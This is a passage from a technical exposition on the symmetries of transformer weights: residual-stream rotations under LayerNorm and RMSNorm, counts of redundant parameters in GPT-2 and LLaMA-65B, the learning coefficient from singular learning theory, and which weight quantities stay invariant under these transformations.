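If the model must keep using LayerNorm, a rotation G must also commute with subtracting the mean, so CG = GC. Applying both sides to **1** gives zero on the right, so G**1** must be a multiple of **1**, and since G preserves length, G**1** = ±**1**. The sign doesn't matter because no layer reads that direction. This leaves O(d−1), the rotations and reflections of the space of vectors whose entries sum to zero. For d = 3, these are the rotations about the axis (1, 1, 1) and the reflections in planes that contain it. Van Nierop derives SO(d−1), the same group without reflections, by observing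 that normalized vectors lie on a sphere in the zero-sum space.

The two-dimensional rotation G fails this test. LayerNorm maps both x = (1, 7) and Gx = (−5, 5) to (−1, 1), but the rotated read weights would have to receive G(−1, 1) = (−1.4, −0.2) to produce the original output.

After step 3, however, the model no longer subtracts a mean, so any G in O(d) works. The result is a valid RMSNorm network that would give wrong answers if someone loaded it into LayerNorm code. If G sends **1** to the last coordinate axis, the last coordinate is zero at every depth and one can delete it. A LayerNorm model of width 768 is therefore an RMSNorm model of width 767, up to a constant factor that the read matrices absorb. Theus and colleagues instead widen a model without changing its function, by replacing G with a taller matrix whose columns are orthonormal.

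Trained models may hardly need LayerNorm's mean subtraction. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that the hidden vectors of GPT-J and Pythia are already nearly perpendicular to **1** before LayerNorm, and that those of Llama-3 8B, trained with RMSNorm, are even closer to perpendicular. It concludes that the subtraction is redundant. Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence of anything learned, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. It also doesn't extend the LayerNorm freedom to O(d). For example, flipping the sign of the second coordinate is an orthogonal transformation, but it turns (3, −3), which has mean zero, into (3, 3), which LayerNorm reduces to zero.

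### When the gains stay separate

Many people work with weight files that store gains as one number per coordinate. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, John Sweeney derives which changes of the stream's coordinates this format allows. He requires the normalized vector, gains included, to rotate along with the stream. The new gain matrix must then be GΓG^T, and it must be diagonal to fit the format. In the two-dimensional example, with gains 3 and 0.5, GΓG^T has rows (1.4, 1.2) and (1.2, 2.1), so the rotation is not allowed because the matrix is not diagonal.

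If all the gains differ, GΓG^T is diagonal only when G is a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and flips the signs of some of them. Two coordinates can mix continuously only if their gains are equal in every normalization layer. Sweeney checked five public models from the Llama-3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Single layers had up to 345 coordinates with tied gains, but no pair was tied in all layers.

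The read and write matrices change as in step 4. The gains are permuted with their coordinates but keep their signs, because the sign flips are already applied to the stream vector. RMSNorm allows all 2^d · d! signed permutations. Under LayerNorm, flipping the signs of only some coordinates changes the mean, so the only allowed changes are permutations, with or without a flip of all coordinates at once, which also flips the shifts β. This leaves 2 · d! signed permutations. T5's "LayerNorm" does not subtract a mean, so it belongs with RMSNorm.

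Sweeney's theorem, as he notes, covers only changes under which the normalization commutes with G. Signed permutations therefore do not give all the weight settings that compute the same function. In the example, if the gains stay at (3, 0.5) and the read weights become (1/3, 6), applying the gains to the rotated stream gives (−3, 0.5), and the activation is −1 + 3 = 2, as it should be. In general, replacing W by WΓG^T Γ^(-1) and leaving the gains alone preserves the activations for any G in O(d), as long as no gain is zero.

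The signed permutations matter for objects that refer to single coordinates, such as a list of the ten most active coordinates. A signed permutation turns this list into another list of ten, whereas a general rotation spreads each coordinate over all the others. Training nevertheless often makes models favour some coordinates.

Sweeney tested the rules by relabeling seven models at random, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. No logit changed by more than 1.3 × 10^(-4). Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a logit by 105.8. When he added output biases to the first layer of TinyLlama and relabeled everything except those biases, a logit changed by 10.1.

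He then trained an adapter, a small update to the weights, for the SST-2 sentiment task and moved it to a relabeled copy of the same base model. The table gives the accuracy.

| Adapter in the relabeled model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted, with signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| Permuted, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| No adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |

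The adapters scored 0.945 and 0.950 in the original models. On Qwen, moving the adapter with the right permutation but the wrong signs did worse than not moving it at all. Random signs negate about half of the update's columns. Each negated column is off by twice its own length, so the expected squared error is twice the squared Frobenius norm of the update.

Signs also matter when one has to recover an unknown relabeling by correlating activations. If coordinate 17 in one copy is minus coordinate 203 in the other, their correlation is −1, and a search for high correlations misses the true partner. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, such a search recovered 49.4% to 49.9% of the permutation, while matching by the absolute value of the correlation recovered all of it.

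These experiments use exact copies, so they confirm the algebra and show how much damage a mistake does, but they don't show that independently trained models differ by a signed permutation. For two 10-million-parameter models trained from different random seeds, the loss barrier was 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 after fitting a permutation and 0.42 after fitting a signed one. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, relabelings fitted on one set of activations predicted held-out activations worse than a constant guess. A dense rotation did better but explained only about 15% of the variance.

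### Gains that no read matrix can absorb

Some models normalize a layer's output before adding it to the stream, so the layer contributes ΓN(u), where u is the output of W_O or W_out. No matrix follows Γ before the addition, so none can absorb it there. Moving Γ into the later read matrices would also rescale what every other layer has written.

A rotated model would need GΓN(u) = Γ'N(G'u) for some new gains Γ' and some rotation G' of u. This gives GΓ = Γ'G', and multiplying each side by its own transpose gives GΓ²G^T = Γ'². The right side is diagonal, so G can mix two coordinates only if their gains have the same size in every output normalization. For typical gains, this leaves only signed permutations, and here no adjustment elsewhere restores the rest of O(d). An output normalization without a learned gain preserves the rotation freedom but removes the freedom to change the overall scale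 g, because every layer's contribution then has a fixed length.

Models such as BERT normalize the stream itself after each addition. They have the same problem, because the skip connection carries the gains forward. Ashkboos and colleagues write their forward pass in this form, and their theorem holds for it when the normalization has no gains. However, gains can be absorbed into the next read matrices only if the skip connection goes around the normalization.

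GPT-2 ties its unembedding matrix to its embedding matrix, so W_U = W_E^T and its logits, ignoring the shift, are W_E^T ΓN(Cx). Absorbing the final gain Γ into W_U would break this tie, because W_U would become W_E^T Γ.

The rotation by itself preserves the tie, because (GW_E)^T = W_E^T G^T. Centring also preserves it, because the unembedding only receives centred vectors. Only the final gain can break the tie. To keep the tie, the gain after the rotation must be GΓG^T. If the gains of the final normalization all differ, this condition alone rules out everything but relabelings. In the tied GPT-2, these are the permutations, with or without a flip of all signs.

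Storing W_U separately makes the absorption possible, so the rotation is a freedom again. For the smallest GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens and d = 768, this adds about 38.6 million numbers to the file without changing any output. Strictly, the untied network is a different architecture, and the rotation is a freedom of that architecture.

### A separate rotation for each layer

Every layer must use the same rotation G because the skip connection multiplies the stream by the identity. Van Nierop removes this restriction by putting his added matrices on the skip connections, so the stream after layer l is R_l x_l + f_l(x_l). Each depth can then have its own rotation, which turns x_l into G_l x_l. The read matrices of layer l are multiplied by G_l^T on the right, and its write matrices by G_(l+1) on the left. The output is unchanged if R_l becomes G_(l+1) R_l G_l^T. An ordinary transformer has R_l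 = I, which stays I only if G_(l+1) = G_l.

If the added matrices are rotations, they don't let the transformer compute any new functions. Choosing any G_1 and setting G_(l+1) = G_l R_l^T at each layer in turn makes every R_l the identity, which leaves an ordinary transformer. Under LayerNorm, the added matrices must also fix **1**, as van Nierop's do.

Separate rotations are still useful because the directions in which activations vary most change with depth. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore rotate the stream between each pair of blocks onto its principal components at that point, and place the connecting matrix G_(l+1) G_l^T on the skip connection. This adds a matrix multiplication at every skip.

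## Counting the free directions and their effect on the learning coefficient

The continuous gauge freedoms form smooth families, so one can count their dimensions. GL(64) has 4,096 dimensions, because any small enough change to the 4,096 entries of an invertible matrix leaves it invertible. O(n) has n(n − 1)/2, one for each pair of axes that a rotation can mix. If only the identity transformation leaves a weight setting unchanged, the orbit through that setting has as many dimensions as the group. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, state that this holds for the head transformations at generic weights. On the query side, if M W_Q = W_Q and W_Q has full rank, M must be the identity.

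Reordering heads or neurons adds no free directions. Twelve heads have 479,001,600 orderings, but these are isolated copies of the network and give no direction in which the weights can move gradually.

### GPT-2 small

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, with head width 64 and stream width 768. Each head has one GL(64) group for queries and keys and another for values and outputs, so the heads contribute 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648 free directions. Van Nierop adds the rotations of the stream that fix the all-ones vector, a group of dimension 767 × 766 / 2 = 293,761. His total is 1,473,409, which is 1.3% of the 117 million parameters he lists and 1.2% of the 124,439,808 in the released model.

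For GPT-2 XL, with 1.56 billion parameters, he gets 11.1 million free directions, or 0.7%. The share is smaller than in GPT-2 small because each attention head has 4 d d_h weights and 2 d_h² free directions, a ratio of d_h/(2d). Both models have d_h = 64, but d is 768 in GPT-2 small and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, so the free share of the attention weights drops from 4.2% to 2%.

Van Nierop's formula doesn't quite fit the released GPT-2, because he lets the rotation act separately on the embeddings at the start of the stack and on the vectors at the end, which amounts to having separate embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 ties the two matrices, so when the final gains all differ, only discrete relabelings remain and the 293,761 rotation directions are no longer free.

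The formula also omits the smaller freedoms from biases and normalization, which the table lists for the tied model. These figures come from multiplying out the freedoms of each component and are not in van Nierop's paper.

| Source | Free directions |
|---|---|
| Coordinates inside the heads | 1,179,648 |
| Key biases, and value biases traded against output biases | 18,432 |
| Gains and shifts of the 24 LayerNorms inside the blocks | 36,864 |
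| Constants added to write columns, output biases and position vectors | 47,128 |
| Constants added to rows of read matrices | 64,512 |
| A vector traded between token and position embeddings | 768 |
| Overall scale of the stream | 1 |
| Rotation of the stream | 0 |
| Total | 1,347,353 |

The bias row has 128 free directions per head. Each LayerNorm inside a block has 768 gains and 768 shifts, which the read matrices and their biases can absorb. The write row is 12 × (768 + 3,072 + 2) + 1,024, because under LayerNorm it has no effect to add a constant to every entry of a column of W_O or W_out, of either of a layer's two output biases, or of any of the 1,024 position vectors. The read row is 12 × (3 × 768 + 3,072), with one free direction for each row of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_in.

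The row with 768 is for a freedom specific to models with learned position vectors. Adding the same vector v to every token embedding and subtracting v from every position vector leaves the stream unchanged. Because GPT-2 also uses the token embeddings as its unembedding, this shifts every logit at a given position by the same amount, which does not change the softmax output.

The known freedoms of GPT-2 small come to about 1.1% of its parameter count, which is 126,056 fewer freedoms than van Nierop's total. Nobody has proved that the list of known freedoms is complete for a whole transformer with biases and LayerNorm, so the true number could be higher.

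### LLaMA-65B

For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, van Nierop reports 201 million free directions, or 0.3% of the parameters. The paper doesn't give the configuration used, but 80 layers of 64 heads with head width 128 and stream width 8,192 reproduce the number. The heads contribute 2 × 80 × 64 × 128² = 167,772,160 directions, and rotations contribute 8,191 × 8,190 / 2 = 33,542,145. With 22,016 neurons per MLP and a vocabulary of 32,000, the same configuration has 65.3 billion parameters, close to the 65.2 billion he lists.

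LLaMA uses rotary positions, which cut each head's query-key freedom from 16,384 dimensions to 128, but his formula counts the full 16,384. It also assumes LayerNorm, while LLaMA uses RMSNorm and therefore has the slightly larger rotation group O(8192). The right-hand column corrects for both differences and includes the small terms. Like those in the GPT-2 table, its figures are calculated from the groups, not taken from a published count.

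| Source | Van Nierop's formula | Rotary group, RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key coordinates | 83,886,080 | 655,360 |
| Value-output coordinates | 83,886,080 | 83,886,080 |
| Rotation of the stream | 33,542,145 | 33,550,336 |
| Normalization gains | not counted | 1,318,912 |
| SwiGLU scales, one per neuron | not counted | 1,761,280 |
| A common vector added to all unembedding rows, and the overall scale | not counted | 8,193 |
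| Total | 201,314,305 | 121,180,161 |

Without the small terms, the corrected total is about 118 million. Nearly all of the difference from 201 million comes from the query-key side. The rotation counts in full here because LLaMA stores its unembedding separately.

### Why the published totals disagree

Wang and Wang report "over 1.1 million redundant dimensions" in their 110-million-parameter Transformer Base model. The heads of a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer and head width 64 contribute 1,179,648 redundant dimensions. This matches the reported figure, which is too small to also include rotations of the residual stream.

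The rotation is missing because the group for the whole model is a product over layers. Each factor changes the weights of one layer and can be chosen independently of the others. Rotating the residual stream changes the embeddings, every layer and the unembedding together, which is why *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, calls it a "coupled rotation". Wang and Wang's second paper describes the group as the head-wise symmetries of attention and notes that the MLP weights do not change under it. That excludes the rotation, which changes W_in and W_out in every MLP.

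The result completely describes the gauge freedoms inside the heads, but the claim that it gives the gauge group of the full model is too strong, because it omits rotations of the residual stream. This omission doesn't change the count for a tied GPT-2. For LLaMA-65B, the product over layers gives 84.5 million free directions and misses another 33.6 million, more than a quarter of the total.

*The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026), a theoretical preprint, counts only directions that also leave weight decay unchanged. Weight decay is a penalty on the sum of squared weights, often added to the loss in training. Rotating a head's coordinates preserves that sum, while stretching them changes it, so the preprint's formula keeps d_h(d_h − 1)/2 dimensions for rotations of the values and d_h/2 for the angles of the rotary planes. For LLaMA-65B this gives 8,192 dimensions per head, or 41.9 million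 in total. The formula again omits the rotation of the stream, which also preserves the sum of squares once the gains have been moved into the read matrices. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* would count no continuous dimensions for the stream, because its signed permutations are discrete.

A count of redundant parameters is therefore meaningful only for a given architecture, including whether the embeddings are tied, and a given set of allowed changes. By every count, exact redundancy is at most about 1% of the weights in the models above. Van Nierop hopes to reduce the resources needed for training and inference by removing it, but the savings are unlikely to be much more than 1%.

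### The learning coefficient

Free directions also enlarge the set of weights that fit the data, and singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, measures how large that set is. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. The learning coefficient λ is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of

ε · d/dε log V(ε).

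If V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ, this expression equals λ. A lower λ means that the low-loss region shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

With one weight w and loss w², the region where the loss is at most ε is the interval from −√ε to √ε, which has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With N weights and the sum of their squares as the loss, the region is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(N/2), so λ = N/2. A weight that never affects the loss adds nothing to λ, so 2λ can serve as an effective parameter count.

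Some losses need a second number besides λ, the multiplicity m, which is one more than the power of log(1/ε) in the volume of the low-loss region. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the loss a²b² for a and b between −1 and 1, which is the loss when the network abx learns the zero function. The low-loss region is a cross around the two axes with area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the target is ab = 1/2 instead, the area is about 2.8√ε, so λ is the same but m = 1. At ε = 10^(-6), the region for the zero function is about eleven times as large as the region for ab = 1/2.

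Watanabe's theorem connects λ to model comparison. The Bayes free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to n data points, averaged over a prior on its weights. When the model can represent the true distribution,

F_n = n L_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term,

where L_n is the average loss at the true weights. Each unit of λ costs log n. For a model with a unique, well-behaved optimum, λ = N/2, which gives the penalty in the ordinary Bayesian information criterion.

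The theorem applies to Bayesian learners, which average over all weights. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### What free directions do to it

Suppose the gauge group gives k free directions at a minimum θ*. Then λ is at most (N − k)/2:

1. Near θ*, choose coordinates (t, z), where the k numbers t run along the orbit and the N − k numbers z run across it, with θ* at z = 0.
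2. Changing t leaves the output unchanged, so the loss depends only on z.
3. The first derivatives vanish at the minimum, so near z = 0 the loss exceeds its minimum by at most C|z|² for some constant C.
4. Every point with |z| below √(ε/C) therefore has low enough loss, and the volume of these points is a constant times ε^((N−k)/2).

V(ε) thus shrinks no faster than ε^((N−k)/2), which gives the bound. Equality holds when the loss also rises at least quadratically in every direction of z, or equivalently when the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has rank N − k. If the Hessian has rank r < N − k, the loss along the remaining N − k − r directions starts at fourth order or higher. Each of these directions contributes at most 1/4 to λ, compared with 1/2 for a quadratic direction, so λ is at most r/2 + (N − k − r)/4 = (N − k + r)/4.

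Graziani (2026) proves both statements in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* for networks with no dead or redundant neurons whose activation functions are powers, such as t³. If the derivative of the map from weights to functions has rank N − k at every weight setting that computes the target, then λ = (N − k)/2 exactly and m = 1. If the rank drops to r at one of these settings inside the allowed region, the bound (N − k + r)/4 applies.

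His result also covers functions that several unrelated orbits compute. In one of his examples, N − k = 8 and exactly three orbits give the same function, yet λ is 4, the same as for a single orbit. The volumes around the three orbits add, which multiplies V(ε) by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. For the same reason, reordering neurons doesn't affect λ.

The restriction to a neighbourhood, or to a bounded region, matters for non-compact groups such as GL(n). Their orbits are unbounded, like the hyperbola ab = 6, and the volume of low-loss weights around a whole orbit can be infinite for every ε.

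### Weights where the coefficient is lower

The bound (N − k)/2 can be far from the true value at special weights. For example, a model could multiply a scalar a by a vector b of length 4, with loss |ab − M|² for a target vector M. This model has five weights and one free direction, which comes from multiplying a by a nonzero constant and dividing b by the same constant.

If M is nonzero, the loss is quadratic in all four remaining directions and λ = 2. If M is zero, the loss is a²|b|², which is zero wherever a = 0, whatever the four entries of b. Only a has to be small, so the volume of the low-loss region is proportional to √ε and λ = 1/2. Although the architecture and its symmetry group are the same in both cases, tightening the tolerance ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the low-loss region by a factor of 10,000 when M is nonzero and by a factor of 10 when M is zero.

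Graziani gives an example with even fewer weights, the network b(ax)^r with r at least 2. Its λ is 1/2 for every nonzero target and 1/(2r) for the zero function, which is 1/6 with a cubic activation. The functions it can represent are the multiples of x^r, which form a straight line with no corner or crossing at zero, so the lower coefficient comes entirely from how the weights map onto that line.

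In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) calculate the learning coefficient for the QK matrix, the product of W_Q and W_K, in a graph transformer, whose tokens are the nodes of a graph. They train only the W_Q and W_K of one head, to match the attention weights of a teacher head with a known QK matrix. Their main assumption is that any change to the QK matrix changes the attention weights on some input, which rules out changes that only add a constant to a row of scores. Under this assumption, the loss near the teacher's weights lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance between the learned QK matrix and the teacher's, so the problem reduces to matrix factorization.

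With d = 768 and d_h = 64, the query and key matrices have 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 entries in total. If the teacher's QK matrix has rank 64, the only free directions are the 64² = 4,096 from GL(64), and the loss is quadratic in every other direction. That leaves 94,208 effective parameters, and λ is half that number, 47,104. The set of 768 by 768 matrices of rank 64 also has dimension 94,208.

If the teacher's rank r is below d_h, the formula is

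λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(d_h − r) − floor((d_h − r)²/4)]/2.

The second term uses a theorem on reduced-rank regression that Aoyagi and Watanabe proved in 2005. The table applies the formula to d = 768 and d_h = 64.

| Rank of the teacher's QK matrix | λ | Effective parameters, 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47,104 | 94,208 |
| 63 | 46,752 | 93,504 |
| 32 | 35,712 | 71,424 |
| 0 | 24,064 | 48,128 |

Subtracting the dimension of the symmetry group from the number of weights would give 94,208 in every row. At rank 32, the 98,304 directions include 48,128 quadratic ones, which each add one to the effective count, and 3,072 exactly flat ones, which add nothing. There are fewer flat directions than the 4,096 dimensions of GL(64) because a transformation that acts only on the unused half of the head's coordinates leaves these weights unchanged. The Hessian is zero along the remaining 47,104 directions,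 but moving along several of them at once changes the QK matrix. Together they add 23,296 to the effective count, a little under half a parameter each.

These values apply to the balanced factorization, in which the unused rows of W_Q and W_K are both zero. A low-rank QK matrix has other factorizations, and Varadarajan and colleagues leave their coefficients open. These can differ from the balanced value. For example, if the QK matrix is zero because W_K = 0 while W_Q has full rank, the loss is quadratic in all 49,152 entries of W_K and flat in those of W_Q, so λ = 24,576, slightly above the 24,064 at the balanced point. Varadarajan and colleagues have not yet compared their formulas with numerical estimates or extended them to a full transformer.

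### Comparing two models

Two GPT-2 small models with generic weights both have 1,347,353 known free directions, so the symmetry lowers the learning coefficient, or at least the bound on it, by about 673,676 in each. The gauge freedoms shared by all weight settings therefore cannot explain a difference in measured coefficients between two checkpoints of one architecture.

Some free directions depend on what the model has learned. In the table, a head whose QK matrix drops from rank 64 to rank 63 loses 704 effective parameters. Two heads that come to share a QK matrix also gain free directions, because their value-output freedom grows from two copies of GL(64), with 8,192 dimensions in total, to one GL(128), with 16,384. As a result, λ falls at least 4,096 below the generic bound.

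A transformation by M multiplies volumes in the W_Q entries by |det M|^d and volumes in the W_K entries by |det M|^(−d). The combined volume is therefore unchanged, and Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that the learning coefficient λ and m are the same along the whole orbit. *Dead Directions* (2026) finds that another exponent is also the same along an orbit, and works this out for the rescaling of ReLU neurons and for constants added to all logits. That exponent is based on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect a model's predictions.

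An estimate of the learning coefficient λ need not be invariant. Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights in a small neighbourhood of the trained ones. For abx with loss (ab − 6)², the low-loss region is a strip along the hyperbola with half-width about √(ε/(a² + b²)), which is about 55 times as wide at (2, 3) as at (200, 0.03). λ is 1/2 at both points, but a sampler with a fixed step size that works well at the first may leave the strip at the second. Varadarajan and colleagues propose using the full-rank QK product, for which λ is known, to test whether an estimator handles this.

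### Effective parameter count

λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, but trained weights almost never have singular values of exactly zero, so the number of effective parameters can depend on the tolerance ε. In the scalar-times-vector example, suppose |M| is 0.01. For tolerances well below |M|² = 10^(-4), M is distinguishable from zero and the volume shrinks like ε², which corresponds to four effective parameters. For tolerances well above that, M is practically indistinguishable from zero and the volume shrinks roughly like √ε, which corresponds to one.

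*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a learning coefficient that depends on the tolerance, λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε), without taking the limit ε → 0. For example, take a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴ and small c. At large tolerances the fourth-order term dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/4, while at small ones the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/2. The changeover is at ε of about c⁴, since the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. The paper gives c^(1/4), which must be a mistake. With c = 0.1, λ(ε) is about 0.26 at ε = 10^(-2) and practically 1/2 at ε = 10^(-8).

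They also replace the training loss with a behavioral loss, which is the average, over the training inputs, of the squared distance between a network's output and the original network's output. Two networks can have the same average training loss and compute different functions, and a volume based on training loss includes both. Also, λ is well defined only at a minimum, and people often want to study networks whose training stopped earlier. The original weights are always a global minimum of the behavioral loss, with loss zero. Matching outputs is a stricter condition than matching the average loss, so the coefficient for the behavioral loss is at least as high as the one for the training loss. They chose the squared distance for convenience and suggest the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, for language models.

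The effective parameter count at tolerance ε is 2λ(ε), computed with the behavioral loss. Moving the weights along an exact gauge freedom keeps the behavioral loss at zero, so the freedom lowers the count at every ε. Directions that are flat only on the training inputs also lower the count, but they are not gauge freedoms. They occur, for instance, when a layer's activations on those inputs span fewer dimensions than the layer has.

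The choice of ε is the weak point, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that one could train the same model from several random seeds and set ε to the size of the variation between runs. The count would then depend on how reproducible the training is as well as on the network, so two laboratories with different training recipes could assign different counts to the same weight file.

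They conjecture that a redundancy-free description of a network that captures its behaviour up to noise of size ε would need 2λ(ε) parameters. This agrees with the geometry for exact symmetries at generic weights, where the quotient by the gauge group has N − k dimensions. The conjecture is harder to assess in other cases. In the QK example at rank 32, the 71,424 effective parameters exceed the 48,128 dimensions of the set of rank-32 matrices, so one could describe the teacher's QK matrix with fewer numbers than the coefficient implies. This is because the coefficient also depends on nearby weights where the rank is higher, which a description of this one matrix can leave out.

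## Which weight quantities are invariant, and how to compute them

The learning coefficient is invariant, but it is a single number for a whole network. Most claims about weights are about parts of the network, such as how strongly a head matches two tokens or how similar two neurons are. Whether such a quantity is invariant depends on which internal coordinates it refers to.

Gauge transformations change coordinates inside a head, in an MLP's hidden layer and in the residual stream. A matrix product that sums over a set of coordinates doesn't depend on the choice of those coordinates, because the transformation and its inverse cancel in the sum. W_O W_V sums over a head's value coordinates, so N cancels, but its rows and columns are still indexed by stream coordinates. W_U W_O W_V W_E also sums over the stream coordinates, so its rows and columns are indexed only by tokens, which gauge transformations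 don't affect.

### Inner products and rotations

Rotating the stream by G turns every write vector v (a column of W_E, W_O or W_out) into Gv and every read vector r (a row of a read matrix after its gains are multiplied in) into Gr. Inner products stay the same, because (Gr)^T (Gv) = r^T G^T G v = r^T v.

Every other rotation invariant is a function of these inner products. Suppose the vectors u_1, ..., u_n have the same inner products as v_1, ..., v_n, and consider the map that sends each linear combination of the u's to the same combination of the v's. The squared length of a combination depends only on its coefficients and the inner products, so this map preserves lengths and extends to a rotation or reflection of the whole space. The two collections therefore lie on the same orbit, and every invariant has the same value on both. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry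 Reduction* applies this to the token vectors of a text and proposes an attention mechanism that computes scores from their inner products alone, but it reports no experiments.

If r is the read vector of a later neuron and v is the write vector of an earlier one, r·v is the amount by which one unit of the earlier neuron's activation shifts the later neuron's input, before normalization divides by the size of the stream. This product would be invariant even without normalization, when any invertible change of stream coordinates is allowed. For example, the product of r = (3, 1) and v = (2, −1) is 5. Doubling the first stream coordinate gives v = (4, −1) and r = (1.5, 1), and the product is still 5, but the length of r drops from 3.16 to 1.80. The length of r and the angle between two read vectors are invariant only because normalization rules out this kind of stretch.

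One has to multiply the normalization gains into the read matrices before computing any of these products. Suppose the later neuron's read weights in the file are (1, 2), behind an RMSNorm with gains (3, 0.5). Their inner product with the earlier neuron's write weights, (2, −1), is 0, which suggests that the two neurons don't interact. Multiplying the read weights by the gains gives (3, 1), and the inner product becomes 5. Under LayerNorm, one also has to subtract the mean from each read row and each write column.

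Whether this happens can depend on the software version. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, explain that TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, previously absorbed gains and centred weights by default when loading a model. Version 3, released in April 2026, added a replacement interface that keeps the original weights unless the user requests the conversion, and version 4 removed the old interface. The same calculation can therefore give different results after an upgrade.

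### The table

"Neither" in the table means that the new value depends on other weights as well as on the old value and the transformation. The table assumes absorbed gains, centred weights under LayerNorm, and a fixed overall scale of the stream.

| Quantity | Head transformation | Head transformation, rotary model | Rotation of the stream | ReLU neuron rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of W_Q | Neither: M mixes its column | Neither: M mixes two rows of a plane | Neither: G mixes its row | Invariant: W_Q unchanged |
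| One entry of W_in | Invariant: W_in unchanged | Invariant: W_in unchanged | Neither: G mixes its row | Equivariant: multiplied by c |
| Norm of W_Q | Neither: M stretches directions unequally | Neither: each plane has its own scale | Invariant: row lengths stay the same | Invariant: W_Q unchanged |
| Cosine between two keys | Neither: M changes angles | Neither: planes stretch separately | Invariant: keys unchanged | Invariant: keys unchanged |
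| QK and OV matrices | Invariant: M and N cancel | Invariant, but QK at offset zero doesn't determine the head | Equivariant: A becomes GAG^T | Invariant: head unchanged |
| One entry of QK or OV | Invariant: matrix unchanged | Invariant: matrix unchanged | Neither: G mixes all entries | Invariant: head unchanged |
| Singular values of QK or OV | Invariant: matrix unchanged | Invariant, with one set per offset for QK | Invariant: G acts as a rotation on each side | Invariant: head unchanged |
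| Singular vectors of QK or OV | Invariant up to sign | Invariant up to sign, one set per offset for QK | Equivariant: u becomes Gu | Invariant: head unchanged |
| Eigenvalues of OV | Invariant: matrix unchanged | Invariant: matrix unchanged | Invariant: GAG^T is similar to A | Invariant: head unchanged |
| W_U W_O W_V W_E | Invariant: N cancels | Invariant: N cancels | Invariant: G cancels twice | Invariant: no MLP weights |
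| Composition score of two heads | Invariant: uses QK and OV | Invariant, but varies with offset where it uses QK | Invariant: norms ignore G | Invariant: heads unchanged |
| Norm of a ReLU neuron's input weights | Invariant: MLP unchanged | Invariant: MLP unchanged | Invariant: length stays the same | Equivariant: multiplied by c |
| Cosine between two neurons' input weights | Invariant: MLP unchanged | Invariant: MLP unchanged | Invariant: angle stays the same | Invariant: positive scales cancel |

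Reordering heads or neurons changes their labels but not the quantities computed for each one. The gauge freedom can multiply a SwiGLU neuron's value vector by a negative number, so only the absolute value of its cosine with another vector is invariant. In models that normalize queries and keys, the cosine between two keys is invariant if measured before the gains are applied.

Whether a weight quantity counts as invariant depends on the group of transformations considered. *Toward Manifest Relationality* considers only rotations that act on queries and keys together, not all of GL(d_h). Under that smaller group, the norm of W_Q and the cosine between keys would both count as invariant, although a plain attention head allows transformations that change them.

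### Singular values and eigenvalues

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as A = U S V^T, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal with nonnegative entries. Rotating the stream by G gives GAG^T = (GU) S (GV)^T, which has the same singular values and rotated singular vectors. For an OV matrix, each term reads along v_i, multiplies by σ_i, and writes along u_i. As with eigenvectors, the signs are arbitrary, because u_i and v_i can flip together. The basis is also arbitrary when singular values are equal. A claim such as "the top singular vector promotes this token" must therefore also specify the sign of v_1.

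For the QK matrix, there is no need to build a d by d matrix. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, use the fact that XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The squared singular values of W_Q^T W_K are then the eigenvalues of the d_h by d_h matrix

C = (W_Q W_Q^T)(W_K W_K^T).

A head transformation changes both factors, but C only becomes M C M^(-1), so its eigenvalues stay the same. The width-two head from the section on attention heads illustrates this:

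| | Before | After M |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of W_Q | 2.65 | 5.66 |
| Norm of W_K | 5.48 | 4.24 |
| C, by rows | (104, 30), (44, 24) | (126, −42), (22, 2) |
| Trace and determinant of C | 128 and 1,176 | 128 and 1,176 |
| Singular values of QK | 10.86 and 3.16 | 10.86 and 3.16 |

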